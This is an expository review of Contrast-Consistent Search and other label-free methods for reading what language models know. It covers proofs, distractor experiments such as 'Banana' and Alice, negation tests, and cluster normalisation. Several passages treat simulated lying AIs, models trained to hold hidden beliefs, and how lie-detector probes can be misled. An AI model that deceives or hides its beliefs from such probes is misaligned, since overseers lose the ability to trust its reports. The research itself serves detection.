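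He later returned to label-free methods at Anthropic. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, presents the method that outperformed CCS on school mathematics and common misconceptions. His co-authors include Jan Leike, who had previously led alignment research at OpenAI, and Samuel Marks, apparently the same Sam Marks who won a prize in ARC's contest. By then, the groups who had worked on ELK and on CCS overlapped to some extent. In 2026 Anthropic published a further study of conditions likely to make such methods fail, including the presence of a salient feature unrelated to truth.

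ARC took a different direction, which it had begun before the CCS paper appeared. In November 2022 Christiano described mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for an explanation of why the diamond appears on camera in ordinary cases, where it appears because it is there, rather than asking the model whether the diamond is safe. If a new plan makes the diamond appear for some other reason, such as a hacked camera, the usual explanation no longer applies and people can reject the plan. This approach doesn't require a direction for truth or a translation of the model's concepts into human ones, but it does require a precise account of what it means to explain a neural network's behaviour. ARC hoped to supply that account with "heuristic arguments", which are less strict than proofs and can be overturned by new considerations.

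Barnes's evaluation team left ARC in 2023 to become METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In 2024 Christiano joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. ARC's remaining researchers continued the theoretical work. In February 2025 they published a conjecture that, roughly, when a computer circuit has a property too unlikely to be a coincidence, there is a short explanation of that property that a computer can check efficiently.

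## Does logical consistency single out truth?

Burns and colleagues expected that few features of a language model besides truth would have opposite values for a statement and its negation, and CCS depends on this. In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that the loss function does not guarantee it. Any combination of yes-or-no answers to a set of questions, however many are wrong, can reach the lowest possible loss.

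### Two short proofs

For the first theorem, choose any rule *h* that assigns each question a 1 for "yes" or a 0 for "no". It could be the true answers or a list of coin flips. Then define a probe that gives the "yes" text of each pair the score *h* and the "no" text the score 1 − *h*. Its losses are

consistency loss = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0

confidence loss = min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0

The consistency loss is zero because its terms cancel, and the confidence loss is zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. The probe's answer to each question, ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))], simplifies to *h*.

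A real CCS probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, because its sigmoid only approaches those values. The second theorem shows that truth has no advantage among probes with less extreme scores either. Given any probe and any rule *g*, we can build a new probe by replacing the original's two scores for a question, *a* and *b*, with 1 − *a* and 1 − *b* wherever its answer differs from *g*'s. The new probe answers every question as *g* does and has the same loss as the original.

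The replacement turns the consistency loss (*a* + *b* − 1)² into (1 − *a* − *b*)², which is the same number. The theorem uses the corrected confidence loss, which depends on the smallest of four numbers. The replacement only reorders those numbers, so this loss doesn't change either. But the average that determines the answer becomes one minus itself, so "yes" becomes "no". The theorem assumes there are no ties because an average of exactly 0.5 would not change. The first theorem also holds for the original confidence loss.

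In the table below, the truth probe answers four questions correctly. The animal probe has the same scores, but flipped wherever the truth probe's answer differs from the answer to "Does the question mention an animal?" Each cell gives the score for the "yes" text and then for the "no" text.

| Question | True answer | Mentions an animal? | Truth probe | Animal probe | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
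| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | No | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Do spiders have six legs? | No | Yes | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | No | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.02 |

Both probes have an average loss of 0.025, and both answer "yes" to half of the questions. The training objective does not favor the probe that gives correct answers about spiders and Paris.

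### Can a linear probe do this?

The theorems allow a probe to give any text any score. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express an arbitrary rule, or that training may never find it. In a companion discussion, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that the burden of proof should fall on those who claim that linear probes find knowledge, since nobody has shown that the probes should find knowledge without also finding many other things.

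Even among linear probes, many can be perfectly consistent when the training set is small. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) observes that a linear probe is perfectly consistent when its weighted sum for one half of each pair is the negative of its sum for the other half. That gives one equation per question, which isn't enough to determine the probe's weights if there are fewer questions than numbers in a hidden state.

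To also fit a chosen set of answers, a linear probe must satisfy two equations per question, one for each half of the contrast pair. Subtracting each group's average makes one equation in that group redundant. So if the hidden states are otherwise independent of each other, 2*n* − 2 numbers per hidden state are enough for the probe to fit any answers to *n* questions, except all "yes" or all "no". Burns and colleagues usually trained on 600 questions, which would take 1,198 numbers. According to *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, hidden states have 4,096 numbers in GPT-J and 1,024 in UnifiedQA. On GPT-J, a linear probe could probably bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero while assigning "yes" to a random half of the questions. UnifiedQA's hidden states are slightly too small to guarantee this.

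With many thousands of questions, the probe can follow a rule only if the hidden states already encode it in a form that a weighted sum can read. The animal rule seems unlikely to meet this condition. A plain animal detector would fail the consistency test because it would give both texts about cats a high score. The probe would have to detect whether exactly one of two things is true, that the text mentions an animal or that it ends in "No". This is an "exclusive or" (XOR), and it isn't obvious why a model would compute it.

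Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, nevertheless claimed that a model which linearly represents two features will also linearly represent their XOR, even when the model has no apparent use for the XOR. Sam Marks thought this was "absolutely bonkers" and ran experiments to refute it, but *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) reports that Shah was right. One possible explanation is that XORs are useful in general, since a weighted sum of two features and their XOR, plus a constant, can compute any true-or-false function of the two features.

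This weakens the linear defence of CCS considerably, because almost any feature of a question could then pass the negation test after combining with the last word. Marks also noted that the number of possible XORs grows exponentially. Ten basic features have 1,013 combinations of two or more. A model could hardly have dedicated capacity for each, but it might not need any if the combinations are by-products of other computation. By-products would presumably have weaker signals than the features the model uses, so CCS might still find truth first. But it would then do so mainly because truth had a stronger signal, rather than because truth was consistent.

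### Counting the directions

A commenter on Burns's companion post reached a similar conclusion by counting. Suppose a hidden state has *d* numbers and the model stores each of *d* facts in its own position. A statement has a 1 in its position and zeros elsewhere, and its negation has a −1 there. For any list of *d* weights, each 1 or −1, the weighted sum is 1 or −1 for every statement and the opposite for its negation. All 2^*d* such lists pass the negation test, and multiplying the weights by 5 before applying a sigmoid gives confident scores of 0.993 and 0.007.

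If a model stored the four questions in the table this way, the weights (1, −1, −1, 1) would give the true answers and (1, −1, 1, −1) would give the animal answers. There are 16 such lists of 1s and −1s, and subtracting the averages eliminates only the two that produce the same answer to every question.

The commenter didn't think real networks store facts like this. He or she thought it more plausible that they store groups of facts, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans don't, or those that go with climate change being real. Late in training, a model that needed the truth could select the right combination of groups instead of building something new. A few hundred groups would allow 2 to the power of a few hundred combinations, most of them as consistent as the truth.

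Another commenter replied that a network cannot have nearly that many features. The number of features grows at most in proportion to the number of parameters, which is roughly *d*² log *d* for a transformer of sensible depth. For GPT-J, where *d* is 4,096, this comes to about 140 million, ignoring constant factors, whereas 2^4096 has 1,234 digits. This matters for Burns's plan because fewer than 30 well-chosen yes-or-no facts can single out one candidate from 140 million, while singling out one from 2^4096 takes 4,096.

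The reply was about the number of features, meaning distinct things that a network computes. The first commenter answered that they had meant any direction with a low CCS loss. The number of such directions is the relevant count for CCS as published, because the loss has no term for whether the model computes or uses what a direction picks out. The first commenter thought the method might improve if directions had to be features in the stricter sense, but did not know how to state that requirement.

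The size of a hidden state doesn't impose a small limit either. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) work out how long a hidden state must be to hold *m* features when only *k* are active at a time. If any decoder may be used to read the features, a length of about *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough. If each feature has to be read with a weighted sum, the required length grows roughly with *k*² instead of *k*, but the number of features that fit is still exponential in the length. Any limit as low as the second commenter's would have to come from what training leads the parameters to compute.

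### Burns's shortlist

Burns never expected negation alone to identify a model's beliefs. He proposed to use CCS to produce a shortlist and then choose from it, which requires four things to be true:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find and list them all.
3. One of them is what the model itself takes to be true.
4. Further label-free tests can pick that one out.

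He usually imagined two to eight candidates, and thought that even 1,024 would probably not make much difference.

He expected a short list because most viewpoints are useless most of the time. When a model reads a random question, it may help to represent whether an answer is true and whether a person would think so. It probably wouldn't help to represent whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt asks about him. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that keeping track of what different political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities believe helps a model predict internet text, but they admit they have no solid evidence that the list is long.

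Both sides may be partly right, because a model may be able to represent thousands of viewpoints while only a few are active for a given text. The shortlist would then depend on the prompt. A prompt that brings up few characters might keep it short, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that the model's own view might not appear under every prompt.

Listing the candidates is hard. Burns suggested finding one truth-like feature and then searching for another that is uncorrelated with it. But truth and human opinion agree on most questions. If they agree on 95% of a balanced set, their correlation is 0.9, so a search that found human opinion first would skip truth. Roger's method, which searches for directions at right angles to those already found, can instead return the same feature many times. To make a useful list, researchers would need a large set of questions on which the candidates disagree,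 and they would have to find those questions before knowing what the candidates are.

The third condition is the assumption about future models that Burns and the ELK researcher discussed. Even if it holds, someone has to confirm it in a particular case. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a central disagreement with Burns and his co-authors. They see no evidence that CCS has ever recovered the model's own view rather than the view of a simulated person who agrees with the human raters.

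#### Questions on which people have no opinion

Burns credited Barnes with the idea of ruling out "what a human would say" by asking questions that only a superhuman model could answer. The human-opinion feature should then give a probability near 50%, while the model's own belief should be a confident "yes" or "no". A reader objected that people are often confident and wrong, particularly when they think they have all the relevant information. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people plainly have no view. The reader agreed that this "might just work".

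Questions on which people have no opinion might help distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks human opinion, but the test is demanding. The confidence loss trains scores away from 0.5, so there is no particular reason to expect a probe that tracks human opinion on easy questions to return 0.5 where people are undecided. The scores in the 2022 experiments were also too poorly calibrated to trust for this purpose. The chosen probe must then keep tracking the same thing on questions where human opinion is firm and mistaken, as in ARC's vault example, where a hijacked camera misleads the people watching.

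The test also eliminates only uncertain rivals. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a very capable model may simulate superhuman agents that would be just as confident as the model. One of them might share all the model's beliefs except on the point in question, because imagining being wrong about something is a normal part of reasoning.

Burns had considered one such rival, a simulated misaligned AI that lies. If the only remaining candidates are this AI's answers and the model's own, the lies are exactly the cases where the two disagree. Burns guessed that a liar has to keep track of when it is lying, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from the liar's internal representations than from the honest ones. This offers a way to tell the two apart, but only when the lies are deliberate, because a simulated agent that is sincerely mistaken has no record of its mistakes. Burns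 also assumed that the real model is not trying to hide its representations, and he presented all of this as a rough sketch.

A commenter suggested rejecting a plan if *any* consistent and prominent predictor puts it in a different class from obviously good plans, which avoids having to choose one predictor. As long as one of the predictors matches the model's own classification, this rule rejects every plan the model classifies as bad, though it also rejects some good ones. But if 2^*d* directions count as consistent, at least one of them will reject any given plan, so the proposal needs some independent measure of prominence or simplicity to limit the number of predictors.

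### Adding more logic

Checking negation is a weak test, and stricter tests exclude many candidates that pass it without tracking truth. The animal rule answers "no" to "Is Paris in France?" but "yes" to "Are cats mammals and is Paris in France?", because the second question mentions an animal. These answers violate the logic of "and". Another reader of Burns's post proposed checking implications too. Under this test, a candidate that accepts "P" and "if P then Q" should also accept "Q".

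Training models to be logically consistent predates CCS. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) turns logical rules into training losses for models that judge how sentences relate. For example, if sentence A implies B, and B contradicts C, then A must contradict C. The framework distinguishes incorrect predictions, which disagree with known facts, from inconsistent ones, which break a rule, so a set of answers can obey every rule and still be incorrect.

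Logical consistency rules out most ways of labeling statements true or false, but it doesn't single out the correct one. With "and", "or" and "not", four unrelated statements generate 65,536 compound statements that differ in when they are true. If the only requirement is that each statement and its negation get opposite labels, there are 2^32,768 ways to label them. If the labels must also respect "and" and "or", only 16 ways remain, one for each way of labeling the original four statements. All 16 are consistent, including one that labels "spiders have six legs" true and "Paris is in France" false.

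Going further requires links between the statements, such as "if Paris is the capital of France, then Paris is in France". People who supply these links are providing labels in another form, but if the candidate's own outputs determine which links hold, any coherent fiction can pass. In 2021, ARC already expected that some dishonest reporter would pass any set of consistency checks.

The reader who proposed implications had a better argument than one from logic alone. Keeping a false picture of the world free of contradictions takes work, as people find when they lie, and that work is less useful to a model for imaginary worlds than for the real one. The model's own beliefs might therefore be the most consistent candidate. This is plausible when the alternatives are the beliefs of ordinary people, which are full of contradictions. It is less plausible when the alternative is a simulated expert's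 beliefs, or a fiction that differs from reality in one respect and can reuse the model's knowledge for everything else.

Strict consistency checks could also reject the right candidate. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a superintelligent system would have fully coherent degrees of belief, because computing them is intractable in general, even approximately. A simple worldview with few facts could easily score better on consistency than a detailed and mostly accurate one. They give a 70% probability that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general are not directly helpful for alignment, and more than 95% that CCS itself is not.

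### What simplicity would have to add

Many sets of answers pass any logical test, so the choice between them depends on the method's other criteria, such as a linear readout or a strong signal. Consistency and simplicity would together single out the truth only if the model evaluated the statements people care about while reading them and stored the results where a simple probe could find them. Its beliefs would also have to be coherent enough to pass the logical tests. Every other set of answers that passes, including the opinions of people and simulated experts, would have to be absent under the prompt in use or noticeably harder for the probe to find than the truth.

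The last requirement is the doubtful one for language models, because they may store human opinion as simply as the truth. Human opinion might be the stronger signal, since it more often helps predict what people write.

Models may store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge they attribute to others. Farquhar and colleagues find this moderately plausible, and they say that demonstrating it in a model's internal workings would substantially change their minds. They tried but failed to devise a test for such a difference. If one exists, a search could look for it directly and rely much less on logical consistency.

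## What do the probes find when another feature is more salient?

The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues do not establish which feature a trained probe will find in practice. To find out, they reworded the questions so that the hidden states would contain a second prominent feature, unrelated to the right answer. They used three models: T5 with 11 billion parameters, which Burns and colleagues had also tested; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

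They trained CCS 50 times on each set of prompts, each time from different random weights. They compared it with two clustering methods: the top principal component and k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting points into groups. A logistic regression probe trained on the correct answers gave an upper limit, but they measured its accuracy on its own training questions, which overstates how accurate it would be on new ones.

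### Banana and Shed

The first experiment used film reviews from IMDb. Each prompt contained a review followed by a statement that its sentiment was "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same extra word.

Every label-free method accurately classified the reviews' sentiment from Chinchilla's hidden states when the reviews had no extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy to 50%. The top principal component and k-means now separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews. CCS gave two kinds of result depending on its starting weights, and many of the 50 probes identified the extra word with 100% accuracy. The labelled probe could still classify sentiment, so the hidden states still contained that information.

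The effect varied between models and tasks. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose between two topics for a text, clustering Chinchilla's hidden states still gave good answers, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the extra word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected, though some of its CCS probes also detected the extra word.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the film-review test on six smaller models, using various pairs of random words. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 53% accuracy and the top principal component 51%, while a probe trained on labels reached 94%.

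### How the extra word gets past centring

Both halves of a pair end with the same extra word, so a probe that detected only the word "banana" would fail the consistency test, as would one that detected only animals. Laurito and colleagues explain the result by supposing that the model also represents a combination of the extra word and the answer, such as their XOR.

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers. The first is 5 if the stated sentiment is "positive" and −5 if it is "negative". The second is 3 if "positive" appears with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −3 otherwise. The third is 1 if the stated sentiment is right and −1 if it is wrong.

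| Review | Extra word | "Positive" text | "Negative" text | Difference after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Banana | (5, 3, 1) | (−5, −3, −1) | (0, 6, 2) |
| Bad | Banana | (5, 3, −1) | (−5, −3, 1) | (0, 6, −2) |
| Good | Shed | (5, −3, 1) | (−5, 3, −1) | (0, −6, 2) |
| Bad | Shed | (5, −3, −1) | (−5, 3, 1) | (0, −6, −2) |

The "positive" texts average (5, 0, 0) and the "negative" texts average (−5, 0, 0), so subtracting the averages removes only the first number. The variance of the differences is 36 for the second number and 4 for the third, so the top principal component lies along the second number and sorts the reviews by their extra word.

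CCS has a similar bias. The two remaining numbers, the second for the extra word and the third for the sentiment, both have opposite signs in the two halves of every pair, so the consistency loss is zero for either. With a weight of 1, the second number gives scores of 0.95 and 0.05 and a confidence loss of about 0.002, while the third gives scores of 0.73 and 0.27 and a loss of about 0.07. A larger weight on the third number would close this gap, so a probe that uses the sentiment can also reach a low loss. This may be why the random starting weights made such a difference.

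Schouten and Bloem measured the bias on ordinary film reviews. For probes trained on the confidence loss alone, the average cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the top principal component was above 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When probes were trained on the consistency loss alone, their directions had almost no similarity to the first few components.

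### Alice's stated opinion

Real datasets are unlikely to have "Banana" at the end of half their questions. In a more natural test, Farquhar and colleagues introduced a character called Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, they added Alice's opinion of whether it was positive or negative, which they chose at random, and then the question "What do you think?"

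On Chinchilla, CCS and both clustering methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment badly. This time the starting weights made little difference to CCS. The problem appeared at every layer the researchers tried, and a single mention of Alice's opinion was enough to cause it in both Chinchilla and T5. For T5-FLAN-XXL, they had to repeat the opinion about five times to get a clear effect. The labelled probe again recovered the sentiment.

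The probes may not have found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that a feature encoding whether the answer repeats the word in Alice's statement would produce the same results. A model could have such a feature without representing anyone's beliefs.

Laurito and colleagues found a weaker effect. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 56% on sentiment, compared with 68% for the top principal component and 85% for the labelled probe. Only a few of the CCS probes seem to have followed Alice's opinion, so most apparently tracked neither her opinion nor the sentiment. A distracting feature can evidently stop CCS from finding the right answer even when CCS doesn't find that feature instead.

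### An opinion the model has to infer

The third experiment used DBpedia again. Half the texts were about companies and the rest were about thirteen other topics. Each prompt began with three worked examples in which Alice chose between two topics. In one version, Alice was always right. In the other, she was an anti-capitalist who gave the wrong answer whenever the right one was "company". Neither version stated Alice's opinion of the final text.

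Farquhar and colleagues used only the texts on other topics to decide which end of each direction meant "true", so a probe that tracked Alice's opinion would be right about those texts and wrong about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla showed this pattern. CCS, the method designed around consistency, was more affected than the clustering methods, which mostly stayed accurate. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the anti-capitalist version had no clear effect on any method.

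Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 runs, whereas the published version of CCS keeps only the run with the lowest loss. It is unclear which kind of probe that rule would have chosen, and their theorems give no reason to expect the right kind to have the lowest loss.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, no CCS probe followed Alice, and the top principal component classified every company text correctly. The models' own answers were another matter:

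| Model | Zero-shot accuracy on companies, Alice always right | Zero-shot accuracy on companies, Alice anti-capitalist |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 17% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% |

The output followed a misleading character, but a label-free method still found the right answer in the hidden states, which is close to what CCS was meant to do. The anti-capitalist prompt also lowered Mistral's zero-shot accuracy on other topics from 98% to 62%, so some of the change in its output was probably confusion. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Chinchilla gave a different result because it is about ten times larger and represents Alice's attitude more prominently. If they are right, the problem could get worse as models get larger.

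### Changing the instructions

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues did not plant a feature. They took questions from TruthfulQA, attached a true or false answer to each, and asked whether the answer was true. One version of the prompt added an instruction to read the question literally and avoid common myths. Another presented this as an instruction to a Professor Smith. Both changes made the label-free methods more accurate on Chinchilla, especially the clustering methods. On T5, most results were close to chance regardless of the prompt.

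Laurito and colleagues considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and got results there that varied too much to interpret. They had more success with CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that includes many misconceptions. On Mistral-7B the average accuracies were:

| Wording | CCS | Top principal component | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Read literally | 73% | 79% | 81% |
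| Professor Smith | 76% | 79% | 81% |

The labelled probe did equally well with all three, so a linear probe could read the information just as easily under the plain wording. The wording affected only how easily the label-free methods found it.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that really detected knowledge would not depend on an instruction to be literal. This seems too strong, because a question about broken mirrors can be read as a question about folklore, and the instruction settles which answer counts as true. But a researcher without labels still can't tell which wording gave the better answers.

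Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the top principal component gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. They take this as further evidence that the consistency requirement has little effect. This evidence is fairly weak, because both methods would tend to get hard questions wrong.

### A test with the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether probes still work on negated sentences. They used the 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model. Following Azaria and Mitchell, they first trained small multi-layer neural networks as probes on labelled statements. These did well on topics they had not seen in training, with accuracies from 69% to 97%. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".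 The ranges below cover three layers of the model.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other topics, no negations | Science facts | 81–83% |
| Other topics, no negations | Negated science facts | 37–41% |
| All topics, plus negated company statements | Negated science facts | 53–60% |
| Other topics, no negations | Company statements | 72–77% |
| Other topics, no negations | Negated company statements | 43–56% |
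| All topics, plus negated science facts | Negated company statements | 57–63% |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, and suggests that the probes often gave a negated sentence the rating that would have been correct for the original. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. LLaMA may still have a representation of truth that handles negation. A probe trained on few negations can fit its training data without finding one, and a probe with several layers can easily overfit.

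Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on contrast pairs made of a sentence and its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers, their average score was above 0.96 for sentences without a negation and below 0.04 for sentences with one. The probes were mostly detecting the word "not", even though centring should have prevented this.

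The likely reason is that the scores come from a nonlinear probe, a network with a hidden layer of 100 units. Centring restricts only linear probes. Two groups of hidden states with the same average can still differ in shape, and a nonlinear probe can use that difference. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results with various other settings, so the nonlinear probe may not be the whole explanation, but it makes their clearest evidence less relevant to ordinary CCS. Schouten and Bloem, using linear probes and different contrast pairs, found that CCS in Llama 2 averaged 99% or more on simple statements about cities, translations and comparisons, but only 54% on RTE, a dataset about whether one text implies another.

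Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that consistency could not single out truth even if the probes worked as intended. One of the alternatives they give is "true and commonly believed". But if a statement is true and few people believe it, neither the statement nor its negation has this property, so a probe that tracked it would break the consistency rule. "Believed by most people" is a better alternative, because it gives opposite answers for a statement and its negation whenever most people believe one or the other.

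### When does a model have beliefs?

All these experiments assume that the model has something for a probe to find. Bender and colleagues, and Shanahan in an earlier essay, had denied this on principle, arguing that a language model only predicts which words follow which, so nothing in it can be sensitive to truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit but still needs beliefs about how companies will perform. Keeping track of what is true might likewise be a good way to predict text, though it does not have to be. They cite evolutionary models in which accurate beliefs, or any beliefs, bring no advantage. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, which neither the training objective nor fluent output settles.

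Finding accurate information in a model does not show that the model believes it. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. By reversing everything the uncle says, this person can forecast the market very well. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he believes the opposite and trades on it.

They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern inside a model represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. An accurate CCS probe is evidence only for the first condition. One could test the second by changing the hidden state along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

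Even a probe that found a belief would not measure its strength. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.4. A CCS probe that output these numbers would have a loss of 0.16, but outputting 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce the loss to 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest testing for degrees of belief with games of chance. If a prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, a good measure should give "The ball drawn is purple" a probability of 0.4.

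Later philosophical work has mostly tried to say what else a belief requires. Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 follow-up proposes conditions based on decision theory and on how researchers measure beliefs in models. *Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects the quick argument that models must have beliefs because they know things. It argues that a belief, unlike other representations, is defective if it is false. When a model represents the mistaken opinion of a character such as Alice, the model has not made a mistake, so the representation is not the model's belief in this sense.

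*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts that the probes in the negation test had probably found "not truth, but something correlated with it". It defends probing on the more modest grounds that a successful probe shows that a hidden state carries some information about the property, and that the information is probably absent if every attempted probe fails. The second inference is unsafe for label-free probes, because CCS and both clustering methods failed on the "Banana" prompts even though a labelled probe could read the sentiment from the same hidden states.

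The experiments in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* inferred a model's degree of belief from its answers, without using its hidden states. The experiments' success with highly capable models supports treating belief as an empirical matter. It doesn't establish that a linear probe could find the belief, because a quantity that predicts behaviour well need not correspond to a single direction in the hidden states.

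### How far the failures generalise

The planted features are artificial, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, and a researcher who knew about "Banana" would delete it. The worry is about patterns that nobody has noticed, and their evidence for such patterns was weaker. They also tried to show CCS finding the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but got mostly inaccurate and inconsistent probes.

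Burns had also warned that CCS might find "what a human would say", and he proposed choosing among several candidates afterwards. Alice's opinion would be one of them. In Chinchilla's hidden states, the reviews still formed smaller groups by sentiment within the two large groups for Alice's opinion, so a search for several directions might have found both sentiment and Alice's opinion. This defence works less well for "banana", which isn't anyone's view of the review, although a few labelled questions would be enough to reject it.

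The age of the models is a third reason for caution. The distractions affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than plain T5, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models have more consistent truth directions. Newer models might therefore be easier to probe.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. The main task was to decide which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. In one version, the prompt included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added odd punctuation to one solution, most methods lost less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually reduced accuracy by less than 2. We would expect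 this pattern if the harm depends on how salient the distraction is.

Canavan and colleagues also used data in which the competing feature occurs naturally. LIAR contains political statements labelled with a fact-checker's verdict and a political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the researchers asked the model whether each statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods, including CCS, gave answers that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. When they asked about leaning instead, the answers matched leaning, as intended. They found a similar pattern in online comments. Even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

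This is better evidence than "Banana", because nobody deliberately added the political leaning. But the wording of a statement often reveals its political leaning, while checking the facts takes specific knowledge that a model with eight billion parameters may not have, so some of the failures on LIAR could be due to ignorance. The mathematics results avoid this problem, since the same methods did better on the same problems without the professor.

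Canavan and colleagues also tried a mixture of mathematics problems and political opinions on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. CCS largely separated the two kinds of question. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that another label-free method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

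Label-free methods can fail even without a rival feature if the target is not salient. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports a test of its own method in which the better of two poems was arbitrarily defined as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

Characters and contexts can also mislead probes trained with labels. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a labelled probe on simple factual questions in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave a few reversed answers, the probe began to score false answers higher than true ones. The researchers retrained the probe with opposite-day examples to work in both settings,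 then had the model read a conversation in which an AI talks about being conscious. The probe still handled basic science correctly, but its scores reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. A conversation in which an AI comes to describe itself as a god had the same effect. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much smaller effect.

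von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found related failures in existing probes for detecting lies. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when they had to tell correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

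Lie detection seems to improve with model capability more for some kinds of lying than for others. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of which read hidden states, on 31 models with between two billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt gave the model a reason to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and used their written reasoning to check for those beliefs. The detectors based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models. A detector that read the written reasoning still reached 82%, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that show up there.

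## Can label-free methods be made to track what a model knows?

If a distracting feature misleads CCS, one remedy is to remove the feature before training the probe. Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalisation, which aims to do this without knowing what the feature is. Ordinary CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "no" texts. Cluster normalisation first sorts the questions into groups that share prominent features, then does this separately for each group.

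In the earlier example of film reviews that ended in "Banana" or "Shed", each text had three numbers. One depended on the stated sentiment, one on the combination of sentiment and extra word, and one on whether the stated sentiment was right. We can add a hypothetical fourth number that is 4 for every "Banana" text and −4 for every "Shed" text.

1. The researcher averages the two halves of each contrast pair. The first three numbers have opposite signs in the two halves, so they cancel. This leaves (0, 0, 0, 4) for each "Banana" review and (0, 0, 0, −4) for each "Shed" review.
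2. A clustering algorithm groups the pairs by these averages and finds two groups. Laurito and colleagues used an algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance.
3. Within each group, the researcher subtracts the average "positive" text from every "positive" text, and does the same for the "negative" texts. In the "Banana" group the "positive" texts average (5, 3, 0, 4), so a good review becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and a bad one (0, 0, −1, 0). The "Shed" group ends up with the same values.
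4. The researcher trains CCS, or finds the top principal component, as usual. Only the number for truth still varies.

On Mistral-7B this raised accuracy considerably in three of four cases:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary averages | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random extra words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random extra words | Top principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
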